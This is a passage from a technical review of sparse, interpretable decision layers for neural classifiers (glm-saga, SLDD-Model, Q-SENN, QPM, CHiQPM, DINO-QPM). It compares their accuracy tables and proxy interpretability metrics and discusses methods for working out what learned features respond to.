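| Label | Toxic-BERT: dense | Toxic-BERT: sparse | Debiased-BERT: dense | Debiased-BERT: sparse |
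|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 83.33 | 82.47 | 91.61 | 87.59 |
| Severe toxic | 71.53 | 67.57 | 63.08 | 55.86 |
| Obscene | 80.41 | 77.32 | 85.36 | 81.50 |
| Threat | 77.01 | 76.30 | 77.49 | 68.96 |
| Insult | 72.72 | 77.14 | 85.63 | 79.28 |
| Identity hate | 79.85 | 74.93 | 76.12 | 71.98 |

For ImageNet and sentiment, the drop in performance is small enough that most people would accept it for a layer they can read. Places-10 has the largest drop of any image task, even though it has only ten classes. Wong and colleagues write that toxicity classifiers generalise better with fewer than ten features per class, but at the sparsity their rule selected, only one of the twelve results improved: "insult" with Toxic-BERT, which gained 4.4 points. The dense layer may have had a poor threshold for a balanced test set, and refitting would move that threshold. Toxic-BERT lost 1.5 points on average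 and Debiased-BERT lost 5.7, so the drop varies considerably even between two networks with the same architecture and task.

### Five features per class

Accuracy falls quickly to the left of the bend. Limiting each class to five features from a frozen ResNet-50 lowers ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 58.0%. Norrenbrock and colleagues also report bird and car results for other networks, including two sizes of the newer Swin Transformer.

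| Network | Birds: dense | Birds: five | Cars: dense | Cars: five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 86.1 | 79.2 | 92.6 | 89.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.6 | 78.0 | 92.1 | 86.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 85.7 | 72.0 | 91.5 | 82.0 |
| Swin, small | 87.0 | 76.5 | 90.6 | 75.5 |
| Swin, tiny | 86.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 | 70.8 |

The five networks have nearly the same dense accuracy, but limiting each class to five features lowers it by between 3 and almost 20 points. The three networks that lose the most also have the fewest features to choose from, with 512 for ResNet-34 and 768 for the Swins, compared with 2,048 for the other two. When a network has fewer features, each one probably has to represent more things, so five of them provide less information about any one class. With only five networks, this explanation is a guess, but the results suggest that dense accuracy is a poor predictor of how much accuracy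 a network will lose with a sparse layer.

In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock and colleagues report two ImageNet accuracies for five features per class on the same pretrained ResNet-50, 58.0% in one table and 62.2% in another. The difference probably comes from how they reduced the layer to five. For the 58.0%, they took the layer on the regularization path with the most features per class, up to a limit of five. The 62.2% may come from the method in the previous section, which an appendix describes for their own models. That method takes a layer with up to ten features per class and deletes the smallest weights. The larger layer is trained with a weaker penalty, so its remaining weights have shrunk less. If this explanation is right, about four of the 18 lost points come from the penalty shrinking the weights, not from having only five features.

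Limiting the total number of features as well lowers accuracy much more on ImageNet. When Norrenbrock and colleagues allowed the ImageNet layer only 50 features, still with five per class, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.8%. For birds and cars, with about 200 classes each, the same limit lowered accuracy by only around two points. Retraining the network to suit the layer raises ImageNet accuracy to 72.8%, so the frozen features are a bigger obstacle than the limit itself.

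*DINO-QPM*, which uses a frozen DINOv2, a vision foundation model, has the best recent result at this sparsity. With five features per class and 50 in total, it scores 88.3% on birds and 94.0% on cars, while a dense layer on DINOv2's usual summary vector scores 87.9% and 91.7%. Reducing this to four features per class and 40 in total made no difference. The features come from a small trained network between DINOv2 and the sparse layer, not directly from DINOv2. Making this network deeper helped greatly with a sparse layer but had no measurable effect with a dense one, so some of the work that the decision layer used to do has moved into a network that nobody can read. For language, most of the evidence still seems to come from BERT.

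### Do the few features carry the prediction?

Lenders sometimes explain a credit decision by naming only the most important factors. Anyone with a dense layer could likewise read only its ten most heavily weighted features, without fitting anything new. Wong and colleagues tested this approach by running each layer with only its most heavily weighted features for each class (ten for images and five for text), and then with only the remaining features.

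| Task | Dense: heaviest only | Dense: others only | Sparse: heaviest only | Sparse: others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.46 | 55.22 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| ImageNet, robust | 28.99 | 34.65 | 45.82 | 19.83 |
| ImageNet, wide ResNet | 72.42 | 48.75 | 73.45 | 0.91 |
| Places-10 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| Sentiment | 53.10 | 91.28 | 90.37 | 50.92 |
| Toxic | 55.35 | 57.87 | 82.33 | 50.00 |
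| Severe toxic | 50.00 | 50.14 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

On ImageNet, the sparse layer keeps most of its accuracy when it uses only its ten highest-weighted features, while the dense layer loses more than 15 points. On the sentiment task, the dense layer does little better than chance with only its five highest-weighted features, and removing those five lowers its accuracy by just 0.2 points. Reading only those features would therefore explain little about how the dense layer makes its predictions.

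The largest weights of a dense layer mislead for three reasons. First, many small weights can together matter more than a few large ones. Suppose ten features have a weight of 0.5 and the other 2,038 have a weight of 0.05, and all of them vary independently and equally. The ten contribute 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 to the variance of the score, while the rest contribute 2,038 × 0.05² ≈ 5.1, about twice as much. Second, large weights can cancel out. Two nearly identical features with weights of 3 and −2.8 would top a list of the largest weights, but together they act like one feature with a weight of 0.2. The elastic net discourages such pairs because it penalises both weights. Third, the original dense layer uses raw features, so a large weight may only compensate for a feature that barely varies. The weights from glm-saga apply to standardised features and are easier to compare.

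But the test probably exaggerates the contrast on text. An accuracy of exactly 50.00% on a balanced set suggests that the reduced layer gives every comment the same label. Removing features can cause this by pushing all scores to one side of the threshold, even if the remaining features still rank the comments fairly well. Readjusting the bias after removing the features would show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to this shift. The same effect may explain the results for severe toxicity, where the full sparse layer reaches 67.57% but neither its five heaviest features nor the others do better than chance. Debiased-BERT's sparse layers for threats and identity hate show the same pattern. For these labels, a reader can't treat the top five features as a summary of the sparse layer.

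On Places-10, the dense layer does slightly better with the ten heaviest features per class than with all 2,048, and it beats the sparse layer by six points. The comparison isn't quite even, because the sparse layer may use fewer than ten features for some classes. Still, a designer who wanted ten features per class could have kept the dense layer's ten heaviest instead of using the elastic net. The other 2,038 features still reach 81.20%, so the network stores the same information many times, and a short list shows only one of several sets of features that would suffice.

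Compared with the standard ImageNet network, the wide ResNet needs fewer features per class and the robust network needs more. In the wide ResNet, ten features per class give nearly all of the sparse layer's accuracy, and the dense layer's top ten score only a point lower. Ten are far too few for the robust network. For a study with human participants, Wong and colleagues chose a sparse layer for this network that averaged 39 features per class and had an accuracy of 57.65%. Robust networks give clearer feature visualizations, so the network whose features are easiest to look at also has the most features to inspect for each class.

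### What the average hides

A drop of 1.79 points on ImageNet means that the sparse layer misclassifies 895 more of the 50,000 test images, on balance. The same drop in average accuracy could come from one extra error in most classes or from getting every image wrong in about 18 classes.

Features per class is also an average, and the elastic net doesn't make every class use the same number. In glm-saga's five-feature layer for ImageNet, Norrenbrock and colleagues found five pairs of classes whose weights had a cosine similarity above 99%. The classes in each pair use almost the same features in almost the same proportions, so only the biases and the overall size of the weights can separate them. For their own retrained models, they compared exactly five features for every class with an average of five. Using exactly five was more accurate on birds (85.1% against 84.3%) and about equally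 accurate on cars. They leave open whether data with both easy and hard classes would do better with different numbers of features per class.

Rare classes are at a disadvantage from the start of the path, because the slope that lets a feature enter depends on the class's share of the examples. Even for a yes-or-no feature that marks the class perfectly, the slope is √(q(1 − q)), where q is that share, so a class with 0.01% of the examples has about a third of the slope of a class with 0.1%. At the same penalty, the rarer class tends to use fewer features, or none. This doesn't show on ImageNet, because its classes are nearly equal in size, but classes in data from hospitals or comment sections rarely are.

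Direct measurements of how a sparse decision layer's accuracy losses are distributed across classes are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from pruning, which deletes weights throughout a network to make it smaller. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that recall, the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly, changed significantly for 170 ImageNet classes when half the weights were removed, and for 372 classes when 70% were removed. The average stayed stable, with some classes gaining recall and a small group losing it. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) found larger losses for under-represented and visually complex classes. Results on text are less consistent. In *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (2024), accuracy on the worst-off subgroup generally fell as sparsity increased on two datasets, but rose on CivilComments, a collection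 of online comments.

It's unclear how far this carries over to sparse decision layers, because pruning damages the features themselves, while a sparse layer only stops using some of them. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) also found that, in small networks that detect intrusions on connected devices, most of the uneven damage from pruning came from using the same recipe for every layer and was avoidable. The disadvantage for rare classes on the elastic net's path might also be avoidable, for instance with a weaker penalty for those classes.

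A designer can check a particular layer by comparing its dense and sparse accuracy on each class, but this requires enough test images per class. With 50 images in a class and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about six percentage points. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) encountered this problem when pruning a vision transformer. At 70% sparsity, per-class accuracy changed about as much as it did with further training and no pruning. At 90%, the changes were mostly due to pruning rather than noise, and two pruning methods hurt largely the same classes.

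In *Balancing Act*, Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) prune networks under a limit on how much accuracy may change for each subgroup. With enough data, a similar rule for decision layers could select the sparsest layer on the path that keeps every class or subgroup within a set distance of its dense accuracy. This rule would probably select more features than the 5% rule, but it would still miss a weakness that the dense and sparse layers share. Norrenbrock and colleagues tested one such weakness on bird photographs in which each species had its own type of background during training and a random one in the test. The dense layer scored 33.8% and the five-feature layer 35.6%, so comparing them would not have revealed the weakness.

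## Retraining the network to suit the sparse layer

With frozen features, a designer can only choose among the patterns that the network already detects. The designer can instead fix a very sparse decision layer and then train the rest of the network further, so that the features change to fit the layer. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet with five features per class, this retraining raises accuracy from 58.0% to between 72.7% and 75.3%, depending on the design.

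A retrained model is a different classifier, though, and its faults may differ from those of the original network. Norrenbrock and colleagues note in *Take 5* that Wong and colleagues kept the features fixed because they wanted to understand the network they had. On the bird photographs with planted backgrounds, the layer with frozen features scored around 35%, about the same as the dense network, while the SLDD-Model, the earliest of the retrained designs, scored 62.6%. Anyone who inspected only the retrained model would badly underestimate how much the original relies on backgrounds.

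Frozen features are the better choice for auditing a classifier that is already in use, even if accuracy is much lower. Someone building a new classifier has no reason to stay close to the old one and will usually prefer to retrain.

### The SLDD-Model

SLDD stands for "sparse low-dimensional decision": each class uses about five features, and all classes together use only 50. *Take 5* builds the model in four steps:

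1. Train a dense network with an extra loss that pushes its features towards different parts of the image.
2. Select 50 of its features.
3. Run glm-saga on those 50 and take a layer with at most five features per class on average.
4. Fix that layer and train the rest of the network further.

The extra loss in step 1, the feature diversity loss, works on the feature maps, before the network averages each map to a single number. Let mₗᵢ be the value of feature l's map at position i, fₗ the feature's average over the map, and k the class that the network predicts for the image. The loss is

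ŝₗᵢ = [exp(mₗᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(mₗⱼ)] · [fₗ / max f] · [|wₖₗ| / ‖wₖ‖]

L_div = −Σᵢ maxₗ ŝₗᵢ

and training minimises the cross-entropy plus β times L_div. The first bracket turns each map into shares that add up to one over the whole grid. The other two shrink the shares of features that are weak in this image or carry little weight for the predicted class. At each position, only the feature with the largest share then counts. Suppose two features both have a scaling factor of 0.5 and each responds at a single position. If they respond at the same position, the sum is 0.5. If they respond at different positions, it is 1, and the loss is lower.

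This separates features by place, which is not quite the same as separating them by meaning. Two features for the colour and the texture of a wing incur a penalty for overlapping, while two features for red patches at opposite ends of the bird do not. Still, the loss helps when features are scarce. On birds it left the dense network's accuracy at 86.6%, but raised the accuracy with five frozen features per class from 81.8% to 84.0%. (Trimming a larger solution, as before, probably accounts for the gap to glm-saga's 78.0%.)

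For step 2, Norrenbrock and colleagues adapt a version of glm-saga that penalises all of a feature's weights as a group, so that a feature enters for every class at once or not at all. They let in only the feature with the largest group of weights, add it to the list, and restart the solver. They repeat this until the list has 50 features.

In step 4, the fixed layer determines which classes each feature has to help identify. If feature 17 has a positive weight for 20 species, training tends to raise it on photographs of those species and lower it on the rest. On ImageNet, fine-tuning added 28 percentage points to the accuracy of the 50-feature model. With all 2,048 features available, still at five per class, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 76.7%, slightly above the dense network's 76.1%. The fine-tuned network had extra training, while the dense one was used as downloaded, already pretrained,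 so the comparison doesn't show that sparse layers are better.

### Why the features have to be shared

The model uses only 50 features, even though 2,048 give higher accuracy, because a network with more features than classes can turn each feature into a detector for one class. A list of such detectors explains little.

With 50 features for 200 species, and five features per species, each feature is used for 20 species on average. A feature that responded to only one of its 20 species would not help recognise the other 19. And if its weight is the same for all 20, a higher value raises all 20 scores equally and cannot single out any one of them. The classifier therefore has to tell species apart by combinations of features, and there are about 2.1 million ways to choose five features from 50.

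Sharing features among classes can also make fine-tuning more stable. On a bird dataset with 555 classes, fine-tuning a DenseNet-121 with all its features lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 64.6%. With 50 features, the same procedure raised accuracy from 71.0% to 80.5%.

But classes that share a feature don't necessarily share a concept. A feature can serve 20 species by responding to a red eye in some and a striped wing in others. The hope is that the network will learn one shared pattern because that is easier than learning several. This is plausible for 20 similar birds but much less so for ImageNet, where each of the 50 features serves 100 classes on average. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues found polysemantic features in such models on every architecture they tested.

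Sharing features across classes probably explains much of the improvement on the planted backgrounds too, because a feature for one type of background would have helped identify few of the species that shared it. But a shared feature could still pick up a shortcut common to many classes, such as open water behind gulls, terns and ducks, and the planted backgrounds do not test for this.

### Q-SENN: three-valued weights

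The SLDD-Model's weights are ordinary real numbers, so training can still turn a feature into a detector for a single class, for example when its weight is 0.9 for one species and 0.1 for 19 others. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) prevents this by allowing only the weights α, 0 and −α, so each class can only have a positive, neutral or negative relation to a feature.

The method starts from the least penalised layer on glm-saga's path and keeps only the largest weights by absolute size, five per class on average. It then rounds each remaining weight to α or −α, matching its sign, where α is the average absolute size of those weights. For example, 0.9, −0.5 and 0.4 would become 0.6, −0.6 and 0.6. After fine-tuning the network to this layer, the method fits a new layer to the changed features, rounds it and fine-tunes again, for four rounds in all. The repetition is meant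 to remove assignments of features to classes that relied on a coincidence in the training data. Features are expected to become more general during fine-tuning, which would make those assignments less useful at the next fit.

Norrenbrock and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Rounding reduced the average share of a prediction that comes from its most important feature from 46.8% to 30.0% (the share would be 20% if five features contributed equally). It also raised accuracy on birds slightly, from 85.4% to 85.9%. On the planted backgrounds, repetition raised accuracy from 63.9% to 67.3%, but rounding lowered it. The model scored 70.0% without rounding, so the version that is easiest to read was not the most robust.

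### QPM: choosing features and assignments together

Q-SENN's classes are still awkward to compare because one may have two features and another nine, some weights are negative, and each class has a bias. In the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), every weight is 0 or 1, every class has exactly five features, and there are no biases. A class's logit is therefore the sum of its five features.

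If the feature sets of two classes differ in one feature, the model can separate the classes only by that feature. The QPM that Norrenbrock and colleagues trained on ImageNet distinguishes Rottweilers from Dobermans only by features of the head. It misclassified a Doberman whose head was out of view as a Rottweiler. Someone who had read the two feature sets could have predicted this error.

QPM starts, like the SLDD-Model, from a dense network (with the diversity loss on the bird and car data) and ends with fine-tuning. In between, a quadratic program replaces glm-saga. Let sⱼ be 1 if the program selects feature j, and wₖⱼ be 1 if class k uses it. The program maximises

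Σₖ Σⱼ aₖⱼ wₖⱼ sⱼ − Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σⱼ bⱼ sⱼ

under three constraints:

- Σⱼ sⱼ = 50, so there are 50 features in total.
- Σⱼ wₖⱼ sⱼ = 5 for every class k.
- Σⱼ wₖⱼ wₘⱼ sⱼ < 5 for every pair of classes k and m, so no two classes have the same five features.

The constants come from the dense network. The constant aₖⱼ is the correlation, across all training images, between feature j and a label that is 1 for images of class k and 0 for others. It is high if the feature is a good sign of the class.

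rᵢⱼ measures redundancy. Each feature has a list of correlations, one per class, and rᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of two such lists, with negative values set to zero. The program ignores all but the highest similarities, since the aim is only to avoid near-duplicates.

bⱼ is a bonus for locality, which is high if the feature's map has a sharp peak when the feature is active.

Suppose the program must choose two of three features. Two are for red eyes and would add 7.5 and 7.3 to the first sum, and one is for bill shape and would add 6.4. Without the redundancy term, the program chooses both eye features, for a total of 14.8. If the redundancy between them is 0.9, the double sum counts it twice, which lowers their total to 13.0. The stronger eye feature and the bill feature total 13.9, so the program chooses them instead.

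In the tests on birds, most of the improvement came from the redundancy term, which lowered the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour from 34% to 23% and raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.0%. Adding the locality term barely changed accuracy.

A designer can also replace the locality term with any other score for features. Norrenbrock and colleagues tried one that favours features with peaks far from the edge of the picture, and gave it a hundred times the usual weight. Accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.9% on the planted backgrounds and fell by half a percentage point on ordinary birds. This only helps a designer who already suspects that the background is a problem.

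### Solving the program

For the birds, the program has 2,048 × 200 = 409,600 possible assignments of features to species, and nearly 20,000 pairs of species that must not have the same set of features. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore start with a looser problem that requires only the right total number of assignments. They solve it with Gurobi, look for classes that have too few features or the same set as another class, add constraints for those classes alone, and solve again. This usually takes less than 4 hours for birds or cars and about 11 hours for ImageNet, on an ordinary processor. The number of training images does not affect the solving time, because the correlations summarise them.

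The solution is optimal only for the relaxed problem. Three days of computation with 250 GB of memory improved the objective on the exact problem by 0.5%, but the resulting classifiers were 0.1 points less accurate. Since the better objective value did not produce better classifiers, there seems little point in spending longer on the exact problem.

On ImageNet, QPM takes 71 hours after the dense network is ready, 60 of which are spent on fine-tuning. The SLDD-Model takes 118 hours. On birds, QPM is slower, taking about five hours compared with two for the SLDD-Model.

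### What retraining gains

All three designs below use ResNet-50, with 50 features in total and five per class:

| Model | Weights | ImageNet (%) | Birds (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | any | 76.1 | 86.6 | 92.1 |
| SLDD-Model | any | 72.7 | 84.5 | 91.1 |
| Q-SENN | −α, 0, α | 74.3 | 84.7 | 91.5 |
| QPM | 0, 1 | 74.2 | 85.1 | 91.8 |

(Q-SENN's 85.9% on birds, in the tests of rounding and repetition, comes from larger images.)

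Most of the gain comes from retraining. On birds, moving from frozen features to the SLDD-Model adds 6.5 points. The retrained designs then differ by 0.6 points, while repeated runs of the same design vary by 0.2 or 0.3. More strikingly, the restrictions don't lower accuracy. QPM, whose weights are all zero or one, does at least as well as the SLDD-Model, whose weights aren't limited to those values, presumably because the features can adjust to whatever the layer requires. Allowing QPM ten features per class instead of five adds 0.6 points on birds and 0.3 on ImageNet, so there is little reason to go above five.

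QPM's ban on negative weights could matter on other data. Norrenbrock and colleagues imagine a collection in which every bird but one has a black beak. A single negative weight would mark the exception, while QPM might have to assign the black-beak feature to all the other birds.

### Scoring interpretability without people

Accuracy doesn't show whether the new features are any easier to understand. Norrenbrock and colleagues use four proxy measures, all in percent:

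- Diversity takes the five most heavily weighted feature maps for the predicted class, scales each by its average size and converts it to shares over the grid. It then adds up the largest share at each position and divides by five. The score is 20% if the five maps coincide and approaches 100% if each has a sharp peak of its own.
- Class-independence is 100% minus the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its top class, averaged over features.
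- Contrastiveness fits two bell curves to the values of each feature and measures how little they overlap. A feature that is clearly either on or off scores close to 100%.
- Structural grounding takes the 25 pairs of bird species that are most alike according to human annotations, and divides the similarity of their weights in the decision layer by the similarity of their annotations.

For birds with ResNet-50, the values are:

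| Model | Diversity | Class-independence | Contrastiveness | Structural grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 57.7 | 98.0 | 74.4 | 34.0 |
| Frozen, five per class | 55.4 | 97.8 | 74.0 | 2.5 |
| SLDD-Model | 88.2 | 96.2 | 87.2 | 29.2 |
| Q-SENN | 93.3 | 95.5 | 93.0 | 23.4 |
| QPM | 90.1 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 47.9 |

Structural grounding is the most informative of these because it at least involves human judgments. The frozen layer's score of 2.5% means that species that look alike to people share almost no features, so comparing their lists would be pointless. QPM does much better than the dense network, while Q-SENN does worse.

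A model can easily score well on the other measures without being understandable. The dense network has the highest class-independence in the table, and a feature that responded at random would score even higher. Contrastiveness depends heavily on the architecture, and even a dense Swin Transformer scores over 98%. QPM's diversity falls from 90% with ResNet-50 to 49% with Inception-v3 and 34% with the small Swin. This drop doesn't show that people understand the Swin's features only a third as well.

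None of the four measures tests whether a feature has one meaning. For example, the feature that separates the Bronzed Cowbird from the Shiny Cowbird rises by almost four times its average value when annotators see a red eye, if only those two species are compared. Over all 200 species, it loses most of that sensitivity because it also responds to other things in other birds. Such a feature can be diverse, class-independent and contrastive, and still mislead a reader who calls it "red eye". In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that measuring interpretability for people requires experiments with people. Until somebody runs them, these scores are best used for comparing designs on the same network.

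### CHiQPM: similar classes with similar features

Pairs of classes that differ in just one feature are the easiest to explain, but QPM produces few of them. To get more, *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) finds the pairs of classes with the most similar correlations in the dense network (100 pairs for the 200 bird classes) and constrains the program to produce at least that many pairs that share four of their five features.

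This creates a problem for fine-tuning. If two species share four of their five features, only the fifth distinguishes them, so the cross-entropy loss acts almost entirely on that feature. In a small worked example, the gradient on the distinguishing feature was about 4,000 times that on the shared ones. Training would then push a feature for red eyes to respond to anything else that sets the species apart. CHiQPM therefore adds a loss that decreases as the average value of the correct class's five features rises further above the average of the other 45, which pushes all five up equally. It also sets negative feature values to zero. On birds, the added loss reduced the share of features active in a typical image from 40% to 22% without changing accuracy.

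With ResNet-50, CHiQPM scores 75.3% on ImageNet, 85.3% on birds and 91.9% on cars. On ImageNet, its accuracy gap to the dense network is less than half of QPM's. Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested ResNet-34, Inception-v3 and the small Swin. Structural grounding on birds rises from 47.9% to 75.0%, near the ceiling of a little over 80% for classes that must differ in at least one of five features. Part of this rise comes from the constraint itself, which forces similar classes to have similar feature sets. But the pairs of similar classes come from the network's correlations, not from the annotations, so the result shows that the correlations and annotations largely agree.

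CHiQPM can also answer with a set of classes when the evidence is incomplete. It ranks the predicted class's features by their strength in the image. If a black bird's neck and plumage are clear but its eye is not, CHiQPM can return all the species whose strongest features are those two. Conformal prediction, a standard statistical procedure, uses held-out images to determine how far to widen the sets so that they contain the correct class at a chosen rate.

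These sets are easy to explain but can be large. To include the right species 90% of the time, CHiQPM's sets need an average of 1.7 species, compared with 1.3 for a conventional method that thresholds the probabilities. At 95%, the averages are 9.1 and 2.4. Norrenbrock and colleagues call these results competitive, which seems fair at 90% but not at 95%.

### DINO-QPM: a trained layer on a frozen network

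*DINO-QPM* is a middle case between frozen and fine-tuned features. It keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains only the small network between DINOv2 and QPM's binary layer. That network takes DINOv2's output for each image patch, computes its own feature maps and averages them. Because DINOv2 never changes, its outputs need to be computed only once, and a training epoch takes 6 seconds, compared with 40 for a ResNet-50 QPM.

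The quadratic program matters more here than with ResNet-50. It reaches 88.3% on birds, compared with 84.6% for the SLDD-Model's selection method and 85.4% for Q-SENN's on the same backbone.

However, the recipe is sensitive to the backbone. The figures above are for the base size of DINOv2. The small version gives 83.4% on birds and the large one 86.5%, so a bigger model is not always better. With the original DINO, accuracy drops to 37.1%. The base model also needs "registers", extra slots that store information about the whole image. Without them, some patches store that information instead, and accuracy falls to 83.3%.

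*DINO-QPM* adds another proxy, plausibility, which is the share of the weighted feature maps that falls on the bird rather than the background. Its model scores 95.0%, compared with 82.9% for a ResNet-50 QPM and 42.6% for the dense layer on DINOv2. Part of the improvement comes from penalizing the maps' total activation, which suppresses scattered responses. The high score is encouraging for a designer worried about backgrounds, but a model can score well even when its maps have no direct connection to the features behind its predictions. One variant, which classified from the summary vector and used the patches only to draw maps, scored 99.2%.

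## Working out what a chosen feature responds to

For each class, a sparse decision layer gives its reader a list of features and their weights, such as "feature 1,207: 0.31, feature 85: 0.12". The network learned these features in training, so they have no names, and the reader has to work out what each one responds to. If feature 1,207 responds to three unrelated things, the reader learns very little from its weight, even though 0.31 is exact.

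### Looking at real examples

The simplest way to see what a feature responds to is to run a collection of photographs through the network and look at the few that give the feature its highest values. These are the kind of inputs the classifier will receive in use, and anyone can view them without special software.

A few photographs usually have several things in common, and the feature could be responding to any of them. If the top nine are all gulls, for example, they share white plumage, a yellow bill, sky and water. Wong and colleagues therefore took the strongest examples from two classes that use the same feature. If the second class is "snorkel", its photographs don't show plumage or bills, so water becomes the obvious candidate.

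A collection may also lack the images that would show what a feature responds to, as the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out. For example, if none of the radiographs has a hospital tag, a feature that responds to hospital tags will seem to respond to something else.

### Synthesising an image

Feature visualization avoids that problem by generating a new image. A program starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the feature's value, changes all the pixels slightly to raise that value, and repeats.

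With an ordinary network, this simple version tends to produce fine-grained noise that means nothing to a person. Wong and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns that people can't see or make sense of. For these networks, they used Lucid, a software library that penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and favours images that still activate the feature after small transformations. This makes the pictures easier to look at, but some of what the viewer sees comes from these constraints rather than from the feature.

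Getting clear visualizations from robust networks takes less extra work. Small pixel changes have little effect on these networks, so the program can raise a feature's value only by making changes large enough to see. For this reason, the main part of the 2021 paper shows visualizations from robust networks and leaves those from ordinary ones to an appendix.

A robust ResNet-50 has different features and lower accuracy than an ordinary one. The study in which people guessed predictions from visualized features also used a robust network. Neither the clear pictures nor the study's result shows that people could read an ordinary network in the same way. When Wong and colleagues searched an ordinary ResNet-50 for spurious correlations, they showed people real photographs instead.

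### Do the synthetic images help?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict the behaviour of single channels in GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014. Participants saw nine example images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% with real photographs as examples, where guessing would score 50%. They also answered almost four seconds faster with real photographs as examples.

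That experiment had only ten participants, but real photographs also helped more than synthetic images in a second one with 23. Participants who saw only one example image were right 65% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% with a real one, and experts did no better than lay people. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, later gave the same kind of task to more than 1,900 people, covering 767 units in nine networks. Real photographs were more helpful in every network. The robust ResNet-50 had much better visualizations than the ordinary one, but even these were far less useful than photographs. Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

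Zimmermann and colleagues also looked for properties that predict how easy a unit is to interpret. They found no reliable relationship with how sharply the unit's map peaks at one place or how rarely the unit is active. This raises doubts about the retrained designs in the previous section, where features are rewarded for sharp peaks and a low share of active features counts as progress.

Synthetic images may help less partly because networks process them differently from real photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) visualized the class outputs of GoogLeNet, where it is clear what each unit should respond to. They then compared how each earlier layer responded to a synthetic "cat" and to photographs of real cats. In the first two thirds of the network, the responses to the synthetic cat resembled those to real cats about as little as the responses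 to photographs of other classes did, and the similarity rose only in the last third. A visualization can therefore activate a unit strongly while producing different activity in earlier layers than real photographs do. They also built networks whose visualizations show arbitrary pictures, with almost no change in how the networks behave on real photographs.

They also prove that knowing which image gives a feature its highest possible value guarantees very little about the feature's values on other images. For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One feature computes 0.9x + 0.1y and another 0.1x + 0.9y. Both are highest when both pixels are 1 and lowest when both are 0, so their visualizations are identical. But when x = 1 and y = 0, the first feature has a value of 0.9 and the second 0.1.

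A guarantee is a high standard for any method, and 82% accuracy is well above chance, so people clearly learn something from visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them alongside real examples to form ideas about a feature, but not to confirm those ideas. That seems right for a sparse decision layer too. If a visualization suggests that a feature responds to hospital tags, the next step is to compare the feature's values on radiographs with and without tags.

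### Finding the part of the input that matters

LIME is usually used to explain a class score, but it can also explain a feature's value. Wong and colleagues take the test image with the highest value for the feature and divide it into superpixels, small patches of similar pixels. LIME hides different combinations of patches and fits a linear regression that predicts the feature's value from which patches remain visible. People can then look at the patches with the largest weights to work out what the feature responds to.

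LIME narrows down what a feature might respond to by showing where in the image it responds. In a photograph of a gull at sea, for example, the important patches may cover the water and leave out the bird. But a patch can still fit several explanations. One around a bird's eye could come from a feature for red, for round things or for glossy surfaces. The pictures in the 2021 paper also use only one image per feature. Wong and colleagues found that further images gave similar results, but those would also have come from the top of the ranking.

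Unlike the image version, the text version of the method uses the whole validation set. It runs LIME on every sentence, averages each word's weight over the sentences that contain it, and draws a word cloud from the 30 words with the highest averages. A second cloud shows the words that lower the feature's value. In the sentiment classifier, the features the sparse layer picked gave clearly positive and negative clouds, while randomly chosen features gave mixed ones.

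Averaging a word's weights across sentences discards context, which is most of what a language model like BERT adds to a list of words. Suppose "unpredictable" has a weight of 0.6 in ten sentences about plots and −0.6 in ten about sound quality. Its average is zero, so it appears in neither cloud, although the feature responds strongly to it every time. Averaging can also rank rare words too high. A word that occurs once with a weight of 0.7 ranks above a word that averages 0.5 over two hundred sentences. And if a feature responds to something other than particular words, such as negation or sentence length, a word cloud cannot show it.

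### Letting a model write the label

An ImageNet layer with five features per class can use 1,627 features in total. Reading them all by hand is slow, so automatic labels are attractive. MILAN generates a short description of a feature from the 15 images that activate it most strongly. CLIP-Dissect uses a vision-language model to find the word that best fits the top 100 images. For language models, GPT-4 has generated explanations from five strongly activating excerpts and then predicted the activations on a few new ones.

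Oikarinen and Weng object to using one model both to write and to grade explanations, because an error in how it represents a concept will affect both steps and produce a misleadingly high score. They therefore use two different vision-language models, one to explain a unit and the other to predict the unit's values from the explanation. Single labels from earlier systems did poorly on this test. Oikarinen and Weng's explanations, weighted sums of several concepts, scored over three times as high on one of the two measures.

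An accurate label can also hide a distinction that the network makes. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to black things and to brown things. A language model would readily summarise these as "dark", but the network may detect the two colours separately and store them in the same feature.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Most of these methods use only the inputs for which a feature is highest. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a feature's effect these inputs account for. They set the units of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 test images. The figures below are averages for the network's last block, which produces the deep features.

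| Strongest images | Share of test images (%) | Share of total effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 13.6 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 39.4 |
| 25,000 | 50 | 84.6 |

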